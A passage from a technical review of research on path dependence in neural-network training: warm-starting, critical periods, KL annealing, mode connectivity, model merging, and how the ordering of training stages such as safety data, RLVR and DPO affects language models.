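| ResNet-18 | 78.0%, 74.4% | 41.4%, 35.0% | 93.6%, 93.5% |
| Three-layer network | 39.4%, 36.1% | 11.6%, 9.9% | 76.7%, 69.4% |
| Logistic regression | 33.8%, 33.3% | 10.2%, 9.9% | 22.4%, 22.2% |

In a longer ResNet run on CIFAR-10, with 350 epochs in each phase, both networks reached the maximum training accuracy, but the warm-started one still did worse on new images. The two networks are therefore equivalent if the standard is equal target loss, but not if it also includes performance on new images. Warm-starting barely affected logistic regression, as theory suggests for a convex loss. With ResNet-18, just a few epochs on the first half of the data were enough to hurt performance on new images.

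Ash and Adams noticed that the new images produced much larger gradients than the images the network had already fitted, so they tried multiplying all the weights by a constant below 1 and adding a little random noise before the second phase. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident, which raises the loss on the old images and brings the two sets of gradients closer in size. In an experiment where the data arrived 1,000 images at a time, a network using a factor of 0.6 matched the accuracy of networks trained from scratch and trained much faster.

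They also tried combinations of batch sizes and learning rates, with learning rates up to 0.1. Some warm-started networks then did as well as fresh ones, but took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had apparently lost what they learned in the first phase. In a hybrid scheme, if the settings that remove an unwanted effect of the auxiliary objective work by erasing what the network learned from it, they may remove the benefit too.

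### What a higher learning rate can undo

Recent work suggests that critical periods are less permanent than they seemed. In the blur experiments, the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so a network that switched to sharp images after 100 epochs learned from them at less than 5% of the initial rate. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) repeated the blur and warm-start experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but reset the learning rate to 0.1 when training switched to the full, sharp dataset. The warm-start gap disappeared and the blur gap almost closed. Larger resets led to better recovery.

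Achille and colleagues had found a critical period with a constant learning rate too, and took this as evidence that a falling rate wasn't the cause. But their constant rate for All-CNN was 0.001, a hundredth of the rate Pawlak reset to. A constant rate that low may be no better than a falling one at undoing the effects of early training.

The reset worked less well when only some classes had been blurry. In one of Pawlak's experiments, five of the ten classes were blurry at first, and the final network often confused those five with the other five. It didn't confuse the always-sharp classes with one another in the same way. Overall accuracy can remain high in such cases, so an average score could hide lasting effects of the early phase.

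Resetting the nominal learning rate may also not be enough if the weights have grown. In networks with normalisation layers, the effective learning rate for plain gradient descent is η/‖θ‖², so doubling the norm of the weights cuts it to a quarter. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, and then on all of it for 70 more. When they reset the learning rate and kept the weights from growing, all three groups reached the same final accuracy. When they let the weights grow, resetting the learning rate alone did not bring the groups to the same accuracy. Pawlak's main runs used weight decay, which limits growth and may explain why a reset closed the warm-start gap there.

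Researchers often call these results "loss of plasticity", but the term covers two problems. A network may become unable to reduce its loss on new data, or it may reduce the loss but generalise badly. One explanation for the first is dead units, which output zero on every example and so receive no gradient. Dead units don't explain the warm-start gap very well. Lyle and colleagues found larger gaps in settings with more dead units, but networks that started from smaller subsets could have extra dead units without a large gap.

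Whether other remedies work depends on the network. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) trained networks for 100 epochs on half the data, then 100 on all of it. Penalizing the size of the weights, or their distance from the starting weights, closed the gap in most of the small models but gave no advantage in VGG-16, a larger one, where gradually rescaling the weights did work. Ash and Adams had found that weight penalties improved warm-started ResNets but also improved fresh ones, so the gap remained.

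Lyle and colleagues found that repeatedly raising the learning rate often helped reinforcement learning agents that trained on Atari games with many updates on limited data, but it made training unstable in some games. Raising the rate repeatedly early in training and then keeping it low worked better.

### When a schedule decides whether a model uses its code

The experiments so far compare accuracy. Variational autoencoders show more directly how two models can reach the same target loss in different ways. In the text version, an encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder reconstructs the sentence from the code. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a KL penalty, which measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes for a given sentence is from one fixed distribution used for every sentence. If the penalty is zero, the code contains no information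 about the sentence.

*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) introduced KL annealing, which raises the weight on the KL penalty from 0 to 1, so the run ends on the standard loss. In the notation used here, the standard loss is the target, the auxiliary objective is the negative of the KL penalty, and λ fades from 1 to 0.

They annealed the penalty because the decoder has two sources of information, the latent code and the previous words of the sentence. At first the code is nearly random, so predicting from the previous words is easier. If the decoder learns to ignore the code, the encoder gets almost no gradient for making the code more informative, while the penalty pushes the code towards carrying no information. Here too, what the decoder learns early removes the gradient that the encoder would need later.

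On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, training without annealing or word dropout (which hides some of the previous words from the decoder) reliably gave a KL of zero. With both techniques, the KL was 2, so the model used its code, but its test loss was slightly worse than an ordinary language model's (a bound of 101 compared with 100). In *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018), a run without annealing produced nearly identical sentences from different codes.

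In *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2019) compared two schedules for raising the penalty to its full weight. One raised the weight once, over 10 of 40 epochs. The other returned the weight to zero and raised it again, for four cycles in total. They tested each schedule with both a constant and a cyclical learning rate.

| KL schedule | Learning rate | Reconstruction error | KL | Total loss |
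|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rise | Constant | 101.93 | 0.858 | 102.78 |
| Four cycles | Constant | 101.30 | 1.457 | 102.76 |
| Single rise | Cyclical | 101.74 | 0.748 | 102.49 |
| Four cycles | Cyclical | 100.61 | 1.897 | 102.51 |

Within each pair the total loss is almost the same, but the cyclical KL schedule leaves about twice as much information in the code. The cyclical learning rate alone doesn't have this effect. In a related experiment on telephone conversations, the model trained with the cyclical schedule gave varied replies, while all five sample replies from the single-rise model were versions of "i'm not sure".

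This is good evidence that models with equal target loss can work differently, but weaker evidence that the difference is permanent. The single-rise run ended with 30 epochs on the full loss, while the last cycle of the other schedule spent only five with the default settings. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that annealing normally needs word dropout or early stopping, because otherwise the KL still falls to zero once the penalty reaches full weight. A longer final phase might therefore have made the two models more similar.

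### When pretraining becomes a handicap

In all of these text autoencoder pairs, the schedules led to nearly equal target losses. But pretraining can leave a model with a worse target loss, even when target data are plentiful. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on English text and then on Python code, and compared their loss on new Python code with that of transformers of the same size trained only on Python.

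Pretraining helped a lot when Python was scarce. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, it helped as much as having about 1,000 times as much Python data. But models with about a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues defined "ample" data as the estimated amount of Python a model needed to come within about 1% of the loss it could reach with unlimited data. Even with 10 or 100 times that amount, small pretrained models did not catch up with those trained from scratch.

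Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* cited it as evidence that current training is highly path dependent, but that conclusion is too broad. The fine-tuning runs used settings tuned for training from scratch on English, and Hernandez and colleagues did not investigate whether better settings would help the small models recover. Given the warm-start results, the learning rate is an obvious possible cause. They also thought that large models might behave differently.

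*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) found that more pretraining steadily reduced the loss on every dataset tested except the house cat genome. Pretraining therefore doesn't usually seem to hurt, but the cases where it does aren't limited to language models. Ash and Adams pretrained ResNets on one image collection and then trained them on another. Pretraining often helped when the second collection was small and hurt when it was large, but they couldn't easily predict where the crossover would be. In both cases, shrinking the pretrained weights and adding noise did at least as well as the better of leaving them unchanged or starting from scratch.

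### The same features by two routes

Grokking, the delayed generalisation that Xu studied in small transformers, is a case where later training does replace what came first. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives the prominent explanation, that the network at first behaves like a linear model with fixed features and only later learns new ones. Lyle and colleagues tested whether they could trigger this change in a small transformer learning addition modulo 117. The model still hadn't generalised after several hundred thousand steps at a low learning rate. Raising the rate to 0.01 made it generalise, but raising it to only 0.001 didn't.

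A network that groks might still differ from one that generalises steadily. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, produced both kinds with the same data, architecture and regularisation by changing only the scale of the starting weights. Their study therefore compares two routes to the same objective, without an auxiliary loss. The tasks were addition modulo 113 and classifying 16×16 grids from the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, as ordered or disordered.

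The two routes led to the same features. In the magnetism task, the final-layer neurons in both kinds of network tracked the energy of the grid. In the addition task, each neuron mostly responded to a single frequency, with an average concentration score of 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference talk on this work by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, also reports matching features on MNIST digits.

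The encodings could still be quite different. In the addition task, steadily trained networks with small starting weights kept their accuracy after much heavier pruning of their smallest weights than grokked networks could tolerate. In the most extreme example, accuracy fell by 5% after 95% of the weights were removed, but that network also had ten times the usual weight decay, so the route wasn't the only difference. The advantage disappeared when Manning-Coe and colleagues raised the batch size from 64 to 200, and in the magnetism task they found no clear relationship between starting scale and how well a network tolerated pruning.

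## Evidence from paths between trained networks

The experiments in the last section judged trained networks mainly by their accuracy. Researchers can also compare the weights directly, by mixing the weights of two networks in different proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture. If the loss stays low all the way from one network to the other, the two share a low-loss region. This test is convenient for comparing a scheduled run with a fixed-objective run because it needs no further training, but networks that pass it can still behave very differently.

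### Loss barriers, curved paths and reordered neurons

Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two networks, and let α run from 0 to 1. The loss barrier between them is

B = max over α of { L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)] }

The first term is the loss of the mixture. The bracket is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one network to the other. If B is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, use a close variant of B. They measure classification error instead of loss, subtract the average error of the two networks, and count the networks as connected if the result is under 2 percentage points.

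Adding a second weight to the double well (x² − 1)² can create a path around the barrier. The loss (x² + y² − 1)² equals the double well when y = 0, but it is zero everywhere on the circle x² + y² = 1. A half-circle therefore joins (−1, 0) to (1, 0) at zero loss, while the straight line between them still crosses a barrier of height 1.

Large networks seem to resemble the circle. Frankle and colleagues note that earlier work had connected image classifiers trained from different random starts by curved paths of nearly constant loss, but not by straight ones. Training won't necessarily follow such a path, though. The gradient is zero everywhere on the circle, so plain gradient descent stays at the first point it reaches there.

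Some straight-line barriers come only from the order of the neurons. For example, a network with two hidden neurons, each of which passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, computes |x| if its input weights are 1 and −1 and its output weights are both 1. Swapping the neurons changes the input weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Averaging the weights of the two networks gives input weights of zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's removes the barrier.

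*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) names two common settings for straight low-loss paths: between networks that shared the early part of their training, and between networks aligned using symmetries such as neuron reordering. Transformers have further symmetries, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses them to lower or remove barriers. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also searches over rotations and other invertible transformations. So a barrier that remains after neuron reordering could still disappear under a better alignment.

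A low barrier shows that no ridge separates the two networks on the line between them, but they may still compute different functions. A convex loss can never produce a positive barrier. In the two-weight model from the convex theory, for example, the target loss is zero all along the line from the fixed-objective endpoint, (1, 1), to the slow-fade endpoint, (2.5, −0.5), yet the two models output 0 and 3 on the input (1, −1).

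Something similar is true inside real networks. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared the internal features of connected image classifiers, layer by layer. The features of a mixture of two networks were close to the same mixture of the two networks' features, apart from scale, even though the two networks' features differed from each other.

### How early training settles the region

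Frankle and colleagues used barriers to find out when in training a network's final region is determined. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random data order and image alterations. With k = 0, the worst mixtures of the two copies did no better than guessing, except for a small network trained on MNIST digits. Copies of ResNet-20 made after 3% of training on CIFAR-10 stayed connected. For ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet, the copies had to be made after 20% of training to stay connected.

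Copies made late in training have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. To check, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning rate schedule for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 and gave every copy a full-length run. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original runs. However, when they measured stability on training images instead of test images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3, a third ImageNet network, never became stable within the range they tested.

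This timing matters for a fading objective because λ is largest at the start. If the linear fade in the opening example began from random weights, the auxiliary objective would still have 96% of its initial weight after 3% of the run, and 70% after 20%. It would therefore be near full strength while early training determined which region the network ended up in.

Stability to data order also doesn't guarantee stability to a change of objective. Kwok and colleagues found that even when ordinary training noise no longer makes networks diverge, a larger perturbation still can. An auxiliary loss that pushes in the same direction for thousands of steps could easily be a larger perturbation than that noise.

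### Joint and sequential training from a shared start

The closest test of a change of objective comes from Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*. They trained a network on one task, then trained one copy of it on a second task alone and another copy on both tasks together. The tasks were either MNIST digits rotated by different angles or different groups of five classes from CIFAR-100.

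The first task's loss stayed low along the straight line from the original network to the joint solution, and the second task's loss stayed low along the straight line from the joint solution to the sequential one. The first task's loss rose along the line from the original network to the sequential solution, because sequential training had made the network forget that task.

In this report's terms, the second task is the target and the first is the auxiliary, so the sequential copy is the fixed-objective run and the joint copy is a run in which λ never fades. The two copies are in the same region as judged by target loss, but they differ greatly in what they can do. In a longer experiment with 20 rotated-digit tasks, average accuracy over all tasks was 46.3% for plain sequential training and 89.8% for joint training.

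Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't try an annealed run, but their result suggests that one would barely move from the joint solution, because the target loss there is already low and fading out the first task would leave little gradient. The annealed run would probably stay connected to the fixed-objective run while performing much better on the first task. Training would then be path dependent without a barrier between the two runs, much as in the two-weight model.

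Simpler measures of similarity were misleading. After five tasks, the sequential solution was closer to the original network than the joint solution was, both in weight distance and on a standard measure of feature similarity, even though it had forgotten more. The shape of the loss near the starting point didn't reliably predict forgetting either. Joint training moved in directions where the first task's loss was nearly flat. With 20 epochs per task instead of five, sequential training also started in flat directions, but the network still forgot the first task before training finished.

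On CIFAR-100, the straight path between the joint and sequential solutions disappeared when the joint run began from different random weights. The path also broke down gradually when the tasks had less in common. Mirzadeh and colleagues used MNIST digits as the first task and pictures of clothing as the second. As they added noise to the clothing pictures or scrambled their labels, the joint and sequential solutions separated. It's hard to say where a pair like debate and imitation would fall on this scale of similarity.

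Replay seems to have much the same effect as joint training. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) reports that a network that revisits stored examples of the first task stays in the low-loss region it found on that task. Mirzadeh and colleagues built a training method based on this, which stores one example per class per task and penalises high loss along the lines to earlier solutions. It reached 82.3% accuracy on the 20 rotated-digit tasks, most of the way to the accuracy of joint training.

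### Barriers between models that generalise differently

A high barrier can be more informative. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues, which had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs but very different accuracy when word order mattered. They measured the largest barrier on any part of the line between each pair of models, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the models into two groups.

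The 12 models in the smaller group behaved as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. The other models were more sensitive to syntax. Juneja and colleagues found similar splits in two more tasks, spotting duplicate questions and judging whether sentences are grammatical. The table gives group averages on ordinary test data and on diagnostic data designed to expose shortcuts. Higher is better on every measure.

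| Task and measure | Ordinary data: larger group | Ordinary data: smaller group | Diagnostic data: larger group | Diagnostic data: smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Duplicate questions, F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammaticality, Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The sentence inference result is striking because barriers computed only on ordinary data still separated the models that ignore word order from the rest. The other two results are weaker. On duplicate questions, the groups differ more clearly on ordinary data than on the diagnostic set, so the split may partly reflect general model quality. On grammaticality, the smaller group contains only one of the 48 models.

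More training didn't merge the groups. In the duplicate-question runs, models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger group, but models near the centre of either group moved more firmly into it. However, a curved path of nearly constant loss joined the two kinds of sentence inference model, and models along it did badly on the word-order test.

BERT fine-tuning normally trains a new output layer together with the rest of the network. When Juneja and colleagues trained the output layer alone first, the barriers became much smaller and the strong clustering disappeared. Training that layer alone is a convex problem, so all the runs should start the second stage from nearly the same place. The order of training changed how many regions the runs ended in, although accuracy on the word-order test shifted only slightly.

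Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, built such differences into the data. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position indicated the label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained without it relied on the rest of the image. Curved low-loss paths connected the two kinds of network, but straight ones didn't, even after the neurons were reordered.

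"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" calls two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave the performance of both unaffected. It conjectures that if there is a loss barrier on the straight path between two networks, after allowing for symmetries, they are mechanistically dissimilar. The paper proves this only for a simplified model with one hidden layer, but its experiments on several datasets agree with the conjecture. It doesn't claim that networks with no barrier between them are similar, and points out that any two solutions of a linear system are connected by a straight path without a barrier, however differently they work.

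Their fine-tuning experiment resembles training with a faded objective. They trained ResNet-18 with the box in 60% of the images, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. It scored 75.7% on images without boxes, but accuracy fell to 23.6% when they put boxes back in random positions. When they kept the box and swapped the picture for a different one, the network still gave the answer indicated by the box 83.4% of the time.

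The clean images contained no boxes, so the final objective did not penalize the network for relying on boxes. In related runs with small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network stayed connected to the original and kept relying on the box. A large learning rate produced a barrier between the two networks and removed the reliance, but it probably also distorted other features. This is consistent with the recovery from blurred images in the last section.

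Lubana and colleagues then forced the network out of its region. They added a term that raises the loss partway along the line to the original network, and another that makes features similar with and without the box. After this treatment, the network scored 74.1% without boxes and 73.4% with misplaced ones, and it followed the box on swapped pictures only 8.75% of the time, which is about chance. Both terms were necessary because the barrier moves the network away from its old mechanism but does not determine which mechanism replaces it.

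### Kirk's argument about large language models

In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Robert Kirk (2023) used this work to argue from four premises that fine-tuning the largest language models is probably path dependent. Kirk means that random seeds and data order change how the finished model behaves, which is a narrower sense of path dependence than the one used for weight schedules.

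1. Linearly connected models use similar mechanisms, so a training process that always produces connected models is roughly path independent.
2. Fine-tuned copies of BERT are often disconnected, while fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa and T5, two other language models, are connected.
3. The difference is that BERT's pretraining stopped far from convergence, the point at which further training would barely lower the loss.
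4. The largest language models see their training data only once and also stop far from convergence.

Kirk suggests that heavy pretraining makes one set of features clearly the most useful, so every fine-tuning run ends up using it. After lighter pretraining, several sets seem equally useful, and different runs end up using different ones. Kirk wrote the post in about two hours, labelled it speculative and said experiments could test the idea.

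The link from connectivity to mechanism is the converse of the conjecture by Lubana and colleagues. This converse held in most of their experiments, but they list exceptions, and the two-weight model is one. Kirk's conclusion only partly needs the link, because it depends more on disconnected models behaving differently than on connected models behaving alike.

The contrast between BERT and RoBERTa is less clear than Kirk suggests. Juneja and colleagues found no distinct groups among fine-tuned RoBERTa models, which also did much better on the word-order test. But the barriers between RoBERTa models were about as large as those between BERT models. Longer pretraining may have removed the split into two strategies without connecting the models. Kirk acknowledges that the T5 evidence came from a study that trained only one pair of models per experiment.

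Later evidence on convergence is mixed. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, as Kirk would expect. But more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning, and stability varied greatly between tasks. Size also seems to matter, because when Fehlauer and colleagues compared models trained from different seeds, only the larger ones began to agree again late in pretraining. Models also agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words and function words than on rare words and content words. A model can therefore be close to convergence on grammar but still far from it on the subject of a particular fine-tuning task.

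*Will it Merge?* (2026) offers similar evidence. It reports that the base model's performance on the fine-tuning data before fine-tuning is a key predictor of how well a fine-tuned model keeps what it learned when averaged with others. This fits Kirk's idea about features better than it fits the premise about convergence. A model that stops pretraining early could still know a task well enough for every run to adapt it in the same way.

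Kirk's conclusion may still be right for many models, but distance from convergence alone doesn't seem to be the reason. The argument is also about random seeds, so it provides little evidence about schedules.

### Wide networks and merged language models

Recent work makes a low barrier even harder to interpret. Researchers used to think that two independently trained networks needed neuron reordering before a straight path could join them. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that making the networks wide enough can be sufficient. Averaging two ResNet-20s at 32 times their normal width cost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 without reordering, and 5.1 points with it. For a VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, the figures were 1.3 and 7.0. (The ResNet result would narrowly fail Frankle and colleagues' 2-point criterion.)

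The explanation is surprising. In these wide networks, each network's weights nearly ignore the other's features. When the two are averaged layer by layer, each network's signal passes through its own half of the weights, and the cross terms vanish. After ℓ layers, the average network outputs

(1/2)^ℓ · (output of A + output of B)

so it acts like a committee of the two. In a four-layer network, the output is an eighth of the committee's average. That doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it makes the network less confident and raises the loss. Ito and colleagues therefore rescaled the outputs before measuring loss barriers, which then came close to zero.

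The straight path exists here because the two networks' features don't interfere, and the networks don't need to have anything else in common. The effect depends on training as well as width, since it disappeared when Ito and colleagues weakened the weight decay. They tested only simple image datasets, so it's unclear how much of this applies to language models.

The optimiser matters in other experiments too. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, averaged pairs of image classifiers that each scored about 75% on CIFAR-100. Averaging raised accuracy by 1.2 points when the networks had trained at a learning rate of 0.2, but by only 0.2 points at 0.01. Larger learning rates also helped in a two-layer language model trained on children's stories, although in the image experiments too much noise spoiled the effect. *Optimizer-Induced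 Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in narrow networks different optimisers can reach solutions with a barrier between them. If two runs differ in both objective and learning rate, a barrier between them can't be attributed to the objective alone.

For language models, most evidence comes from merging, which means averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models to combine their abilities. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned from one checkpoint as much better connected than models trained independently. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that barriers between language models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains only a small addition to the weights, rose with longer fine-tuning but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference length. If the barriers are measured in ordinary cross-entropy, the perplexity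 of the worst mixture would be up to 1.4 times as high, so calling these models connected would be generous.

Merged models also show how much behaviour can vary within a connected region. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) interpolates between an "Instruct" model and a "Thinking" version that reasons at length before answering, and finds that the models in between work. If a straight path can join those two, it should also be able to join an annealed run to a fixed-objective run that behaves differently.

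Successful merging isn't a fixed property of a model either. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) finds that it depends on the partner and the merging method, and that the same measured property can help under one method and hurt under another. *Will it Merge?* concludes instead that success depends mainly on the individual model and not on its partners.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied the area around individual models instead of paths between them. They moved the weights of several models in random directions and found that benchmark scores stayed exactly the same for some distance, then collapsed. These flat regions grew with model size. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the researchers established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions left the score on a safety benchmark unchanged at their chosen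 noise level.

But training doesn't move the weights in random directions. The flat region was narrower along the path to a version fine-tuned on data unlike the original, and it nearly vanished in the worst direction. Its width also varied by ability. Coding had a narrower region than safety in Llama and Qwen, while Mistral's safety region was narrow. So a leftover difference from an auxiliary objective might affect one ability and not another.

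The flatness comes partly from marking each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihood instead, the loss changed smoothly. Within the flat region, the models often worded their answers differently but were still correct. A scheduled run and a fixed-objective run could easily differ in this way and still get equal benchmark scores.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies measured the barrier between an annealed run and its fixed-objective counterpart. A barrier clearly higher than those between ordinary seeds could show that the faded auxiliary objective sent the run to a different region, provided the barrier remained after a good search over symmetries. If the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues holds, the two networks would then use different mechanisms and probably behave differently off-distribution. A low barrier would show that the loss rises little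 along the line between the runs, but it wouldn't show that the auxiliary objective had no lasting effect.

The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could start from one checkpoint and train, say, five seeds on the target alone and five with an auxiliary objective that fades out. Both groups would use the same optimiser, learning rates and final target-only phase. A third group, trained jointly throughout, would show the effect of keeping the auxiliary objective. Researchers would then measure barriers in the target loss within and between the groups, and test all the models on inputs that the target data don't cover.

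It would also help to measure the auxiliary loss along the same paths. In the two-weight model, it falls from 2.5 at one endpoint to 0.25 at the other, a difference that a barrier test on the target loss alone would miss.

Frankle and colleagues' copying method could show when the auxiliary objective has its effect. At several points during the fade, the experimenter would copy the run, remove the auxiliary objective from one copy immediately, and let the other finish the fade. If copies made after a certain point always end up connected, the fade after that point doesn't affect which region the run reaches. Repeating the comparison with a longer target-only phase would show whether any remaining differences in behaviour are shrinking.

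In Hubinger's hybrid, the imitation target depends on the model, so the experimenter would first have to score both runs on the same fixed set of questions and answers.

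## Language models given the same training stages in different orders

Some studies of language models come close to that experiment by changing the order or timing of whole training stages, whereas Zhang and colleagues faded one objective out. A clean test of order would give two models the same data, amount of training and final objective. Most of these studies fail to match at least one of these, often because moving a stage also changes how much of it the model receives. But they measure behaviour in more ways than the runs on English and Russian text, which were compared only by loss.

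### Safety data at the start of pretraining or later

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each and varied when safety training began. They made the safety data by rewriting some harmful web pages to explain the dangers and turning the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs they also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text. These interventions began at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or not at all. Until they began, the model trained only on safe text.

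The target objective here is the mixture with safety interventions. The fixed-objective run trains on this mixture from the start, while the other runs train on a different objective first and then switch. Even the run that switched at 60% trained on the final mixture for 240 billion tokens, but it still behaved differently from the fixed-objective run.

With ordinary sampling, the models that switched at 20% or 60% were the least likely to complete harmful prompts, and the model that never switched was the most likely. The models that had switched partway were still the safest after Sam and colleagues gave all the models the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. The differences were clearest after an epoch of fine-tuning on school maths problems, when the model that switched at 20% did best.

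The best time to start depended on how the model generated its answers. Sam and colleagues also tested SafeBeam, a method that develops ten continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half most likely to produce the warning tag next. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was usually best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. But against an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, SafeBeam worked much better for models that had switched at 20% or 60%. With ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference against this attack.

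These runs used the same total number of tokens, but models that started safety training later saw less safety data. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing itself matters, since more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer. That doesn't follow, because the best amount could be less than the maximum. One could separate the two explanations by spreading the safety data from the 20% run evenly over all 600 billion tokens.

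Timing may also have affected the models' factual recall. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, was 12.7% for the model with interventions from the start and 5.8% for the one that switched at 60%. The average over seven benchmarks differed by less than two points.

### Reinforcement learning with or without imitation first

For maths and code, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards an answer when a program confirms it is correct. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

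In the usual pipeline, the model learns to imitate worked solutions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before it starts RLVR. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested whether SFT is necessary. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. From each of several checkpoints during pretraining, they trained one copy with RLVR alone, one with SFT alone, and one with SFT followed by RLVR on the same questions. The RLVR-only copy is the fixed-objective run, because RLVR is the final objective of the full pipeline. Compute wasn't equal, because they trained every stage to convergence, and the SFT copies also had worked solutions to learn from.

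On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, RLVR alone raised accuracy from about 2% to 18% at the checkpoint with 4 billion tokens of pretraining, and it matched the full pipeline from 10 billion tokens onwards. On the harder competition problems in MATH, the full pipeline stayed ahead at every checkpoint. A larger model with 4 billion parameters had the same gap, but adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining narrowed it.

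Models that reached equal accuracy by different routes still differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues also measured pass@32, the probability that at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct. When RLVR followed SFT, it raised accuracy on single answers but slightly lowered pass@32, whereas RLVR alone raised both. On six benchmarks outside maths, every recipe with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 percentage points, while RLVR alone left performance almost unchanged. Running RLVR to convergence after SFT didn't restore the lost performance, which isn't surprising, since the reward depended only on maths answers.

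The study also tested a form of joint training in which each step moved the weights by the average of an RLVR update and an SFT update. Among the recipes with one worked solution per question, this gave the best pass@32 at every checkpoint and preserved performance outside maths. However, its accuracy on single answers was lower than with either RLVR or SFT alone. The researchers weighted the two updates equally throughout, so it is unclear where a run that faded out the SFT update would have ended.

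On checkpoints with fewer than 10 billion tokens of pretraining, RLVR failed with some random seeds. In one pair of runs, the training rewards were nearly identical, but only one model improved much on GSM8K. Bansal and colleagues report the seeds that worked, so their results for these checkpoints show what RLVR can achieve, which may be better than what it usually achieves.

### Two rounds of DPO in either order

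Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, compared orders more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one preference objective and then another, in both orders, for four pairs of objectives. Both orders used the same preference comparisons and the same number of steps, so total data and compute were equal. They did not train a model on both objectives at once, but the models saved after the first stage can serve as single-objective runs with about half as much training. Each run used one seed.

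HH-RLHF, one of the four datasets, contains separate comparisons for harmlessness and helpfulness. Bhandari and colleagues measured how much more strongly each model favoured the preferred responses than the original model did. When harmlessness came first, the margins were 0.707 for harmlessness and 0.283 for helpfulness. When helpfulness came first, they were 0.609 and 0.228. The harmlessness-first order was better on both measures, so the later stage did not simply overwrite the earlier one. Training on one objective alone gave margins of 0.925 for harmlessness or 0.731 for helpfulness, so adding the other objective reduced the margins more than choosing the worse order did.

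Swapping the stages also changed the losses. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the DPO loss is −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and

m = β·[ln(π(w)/π(l)) − ln(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l))]

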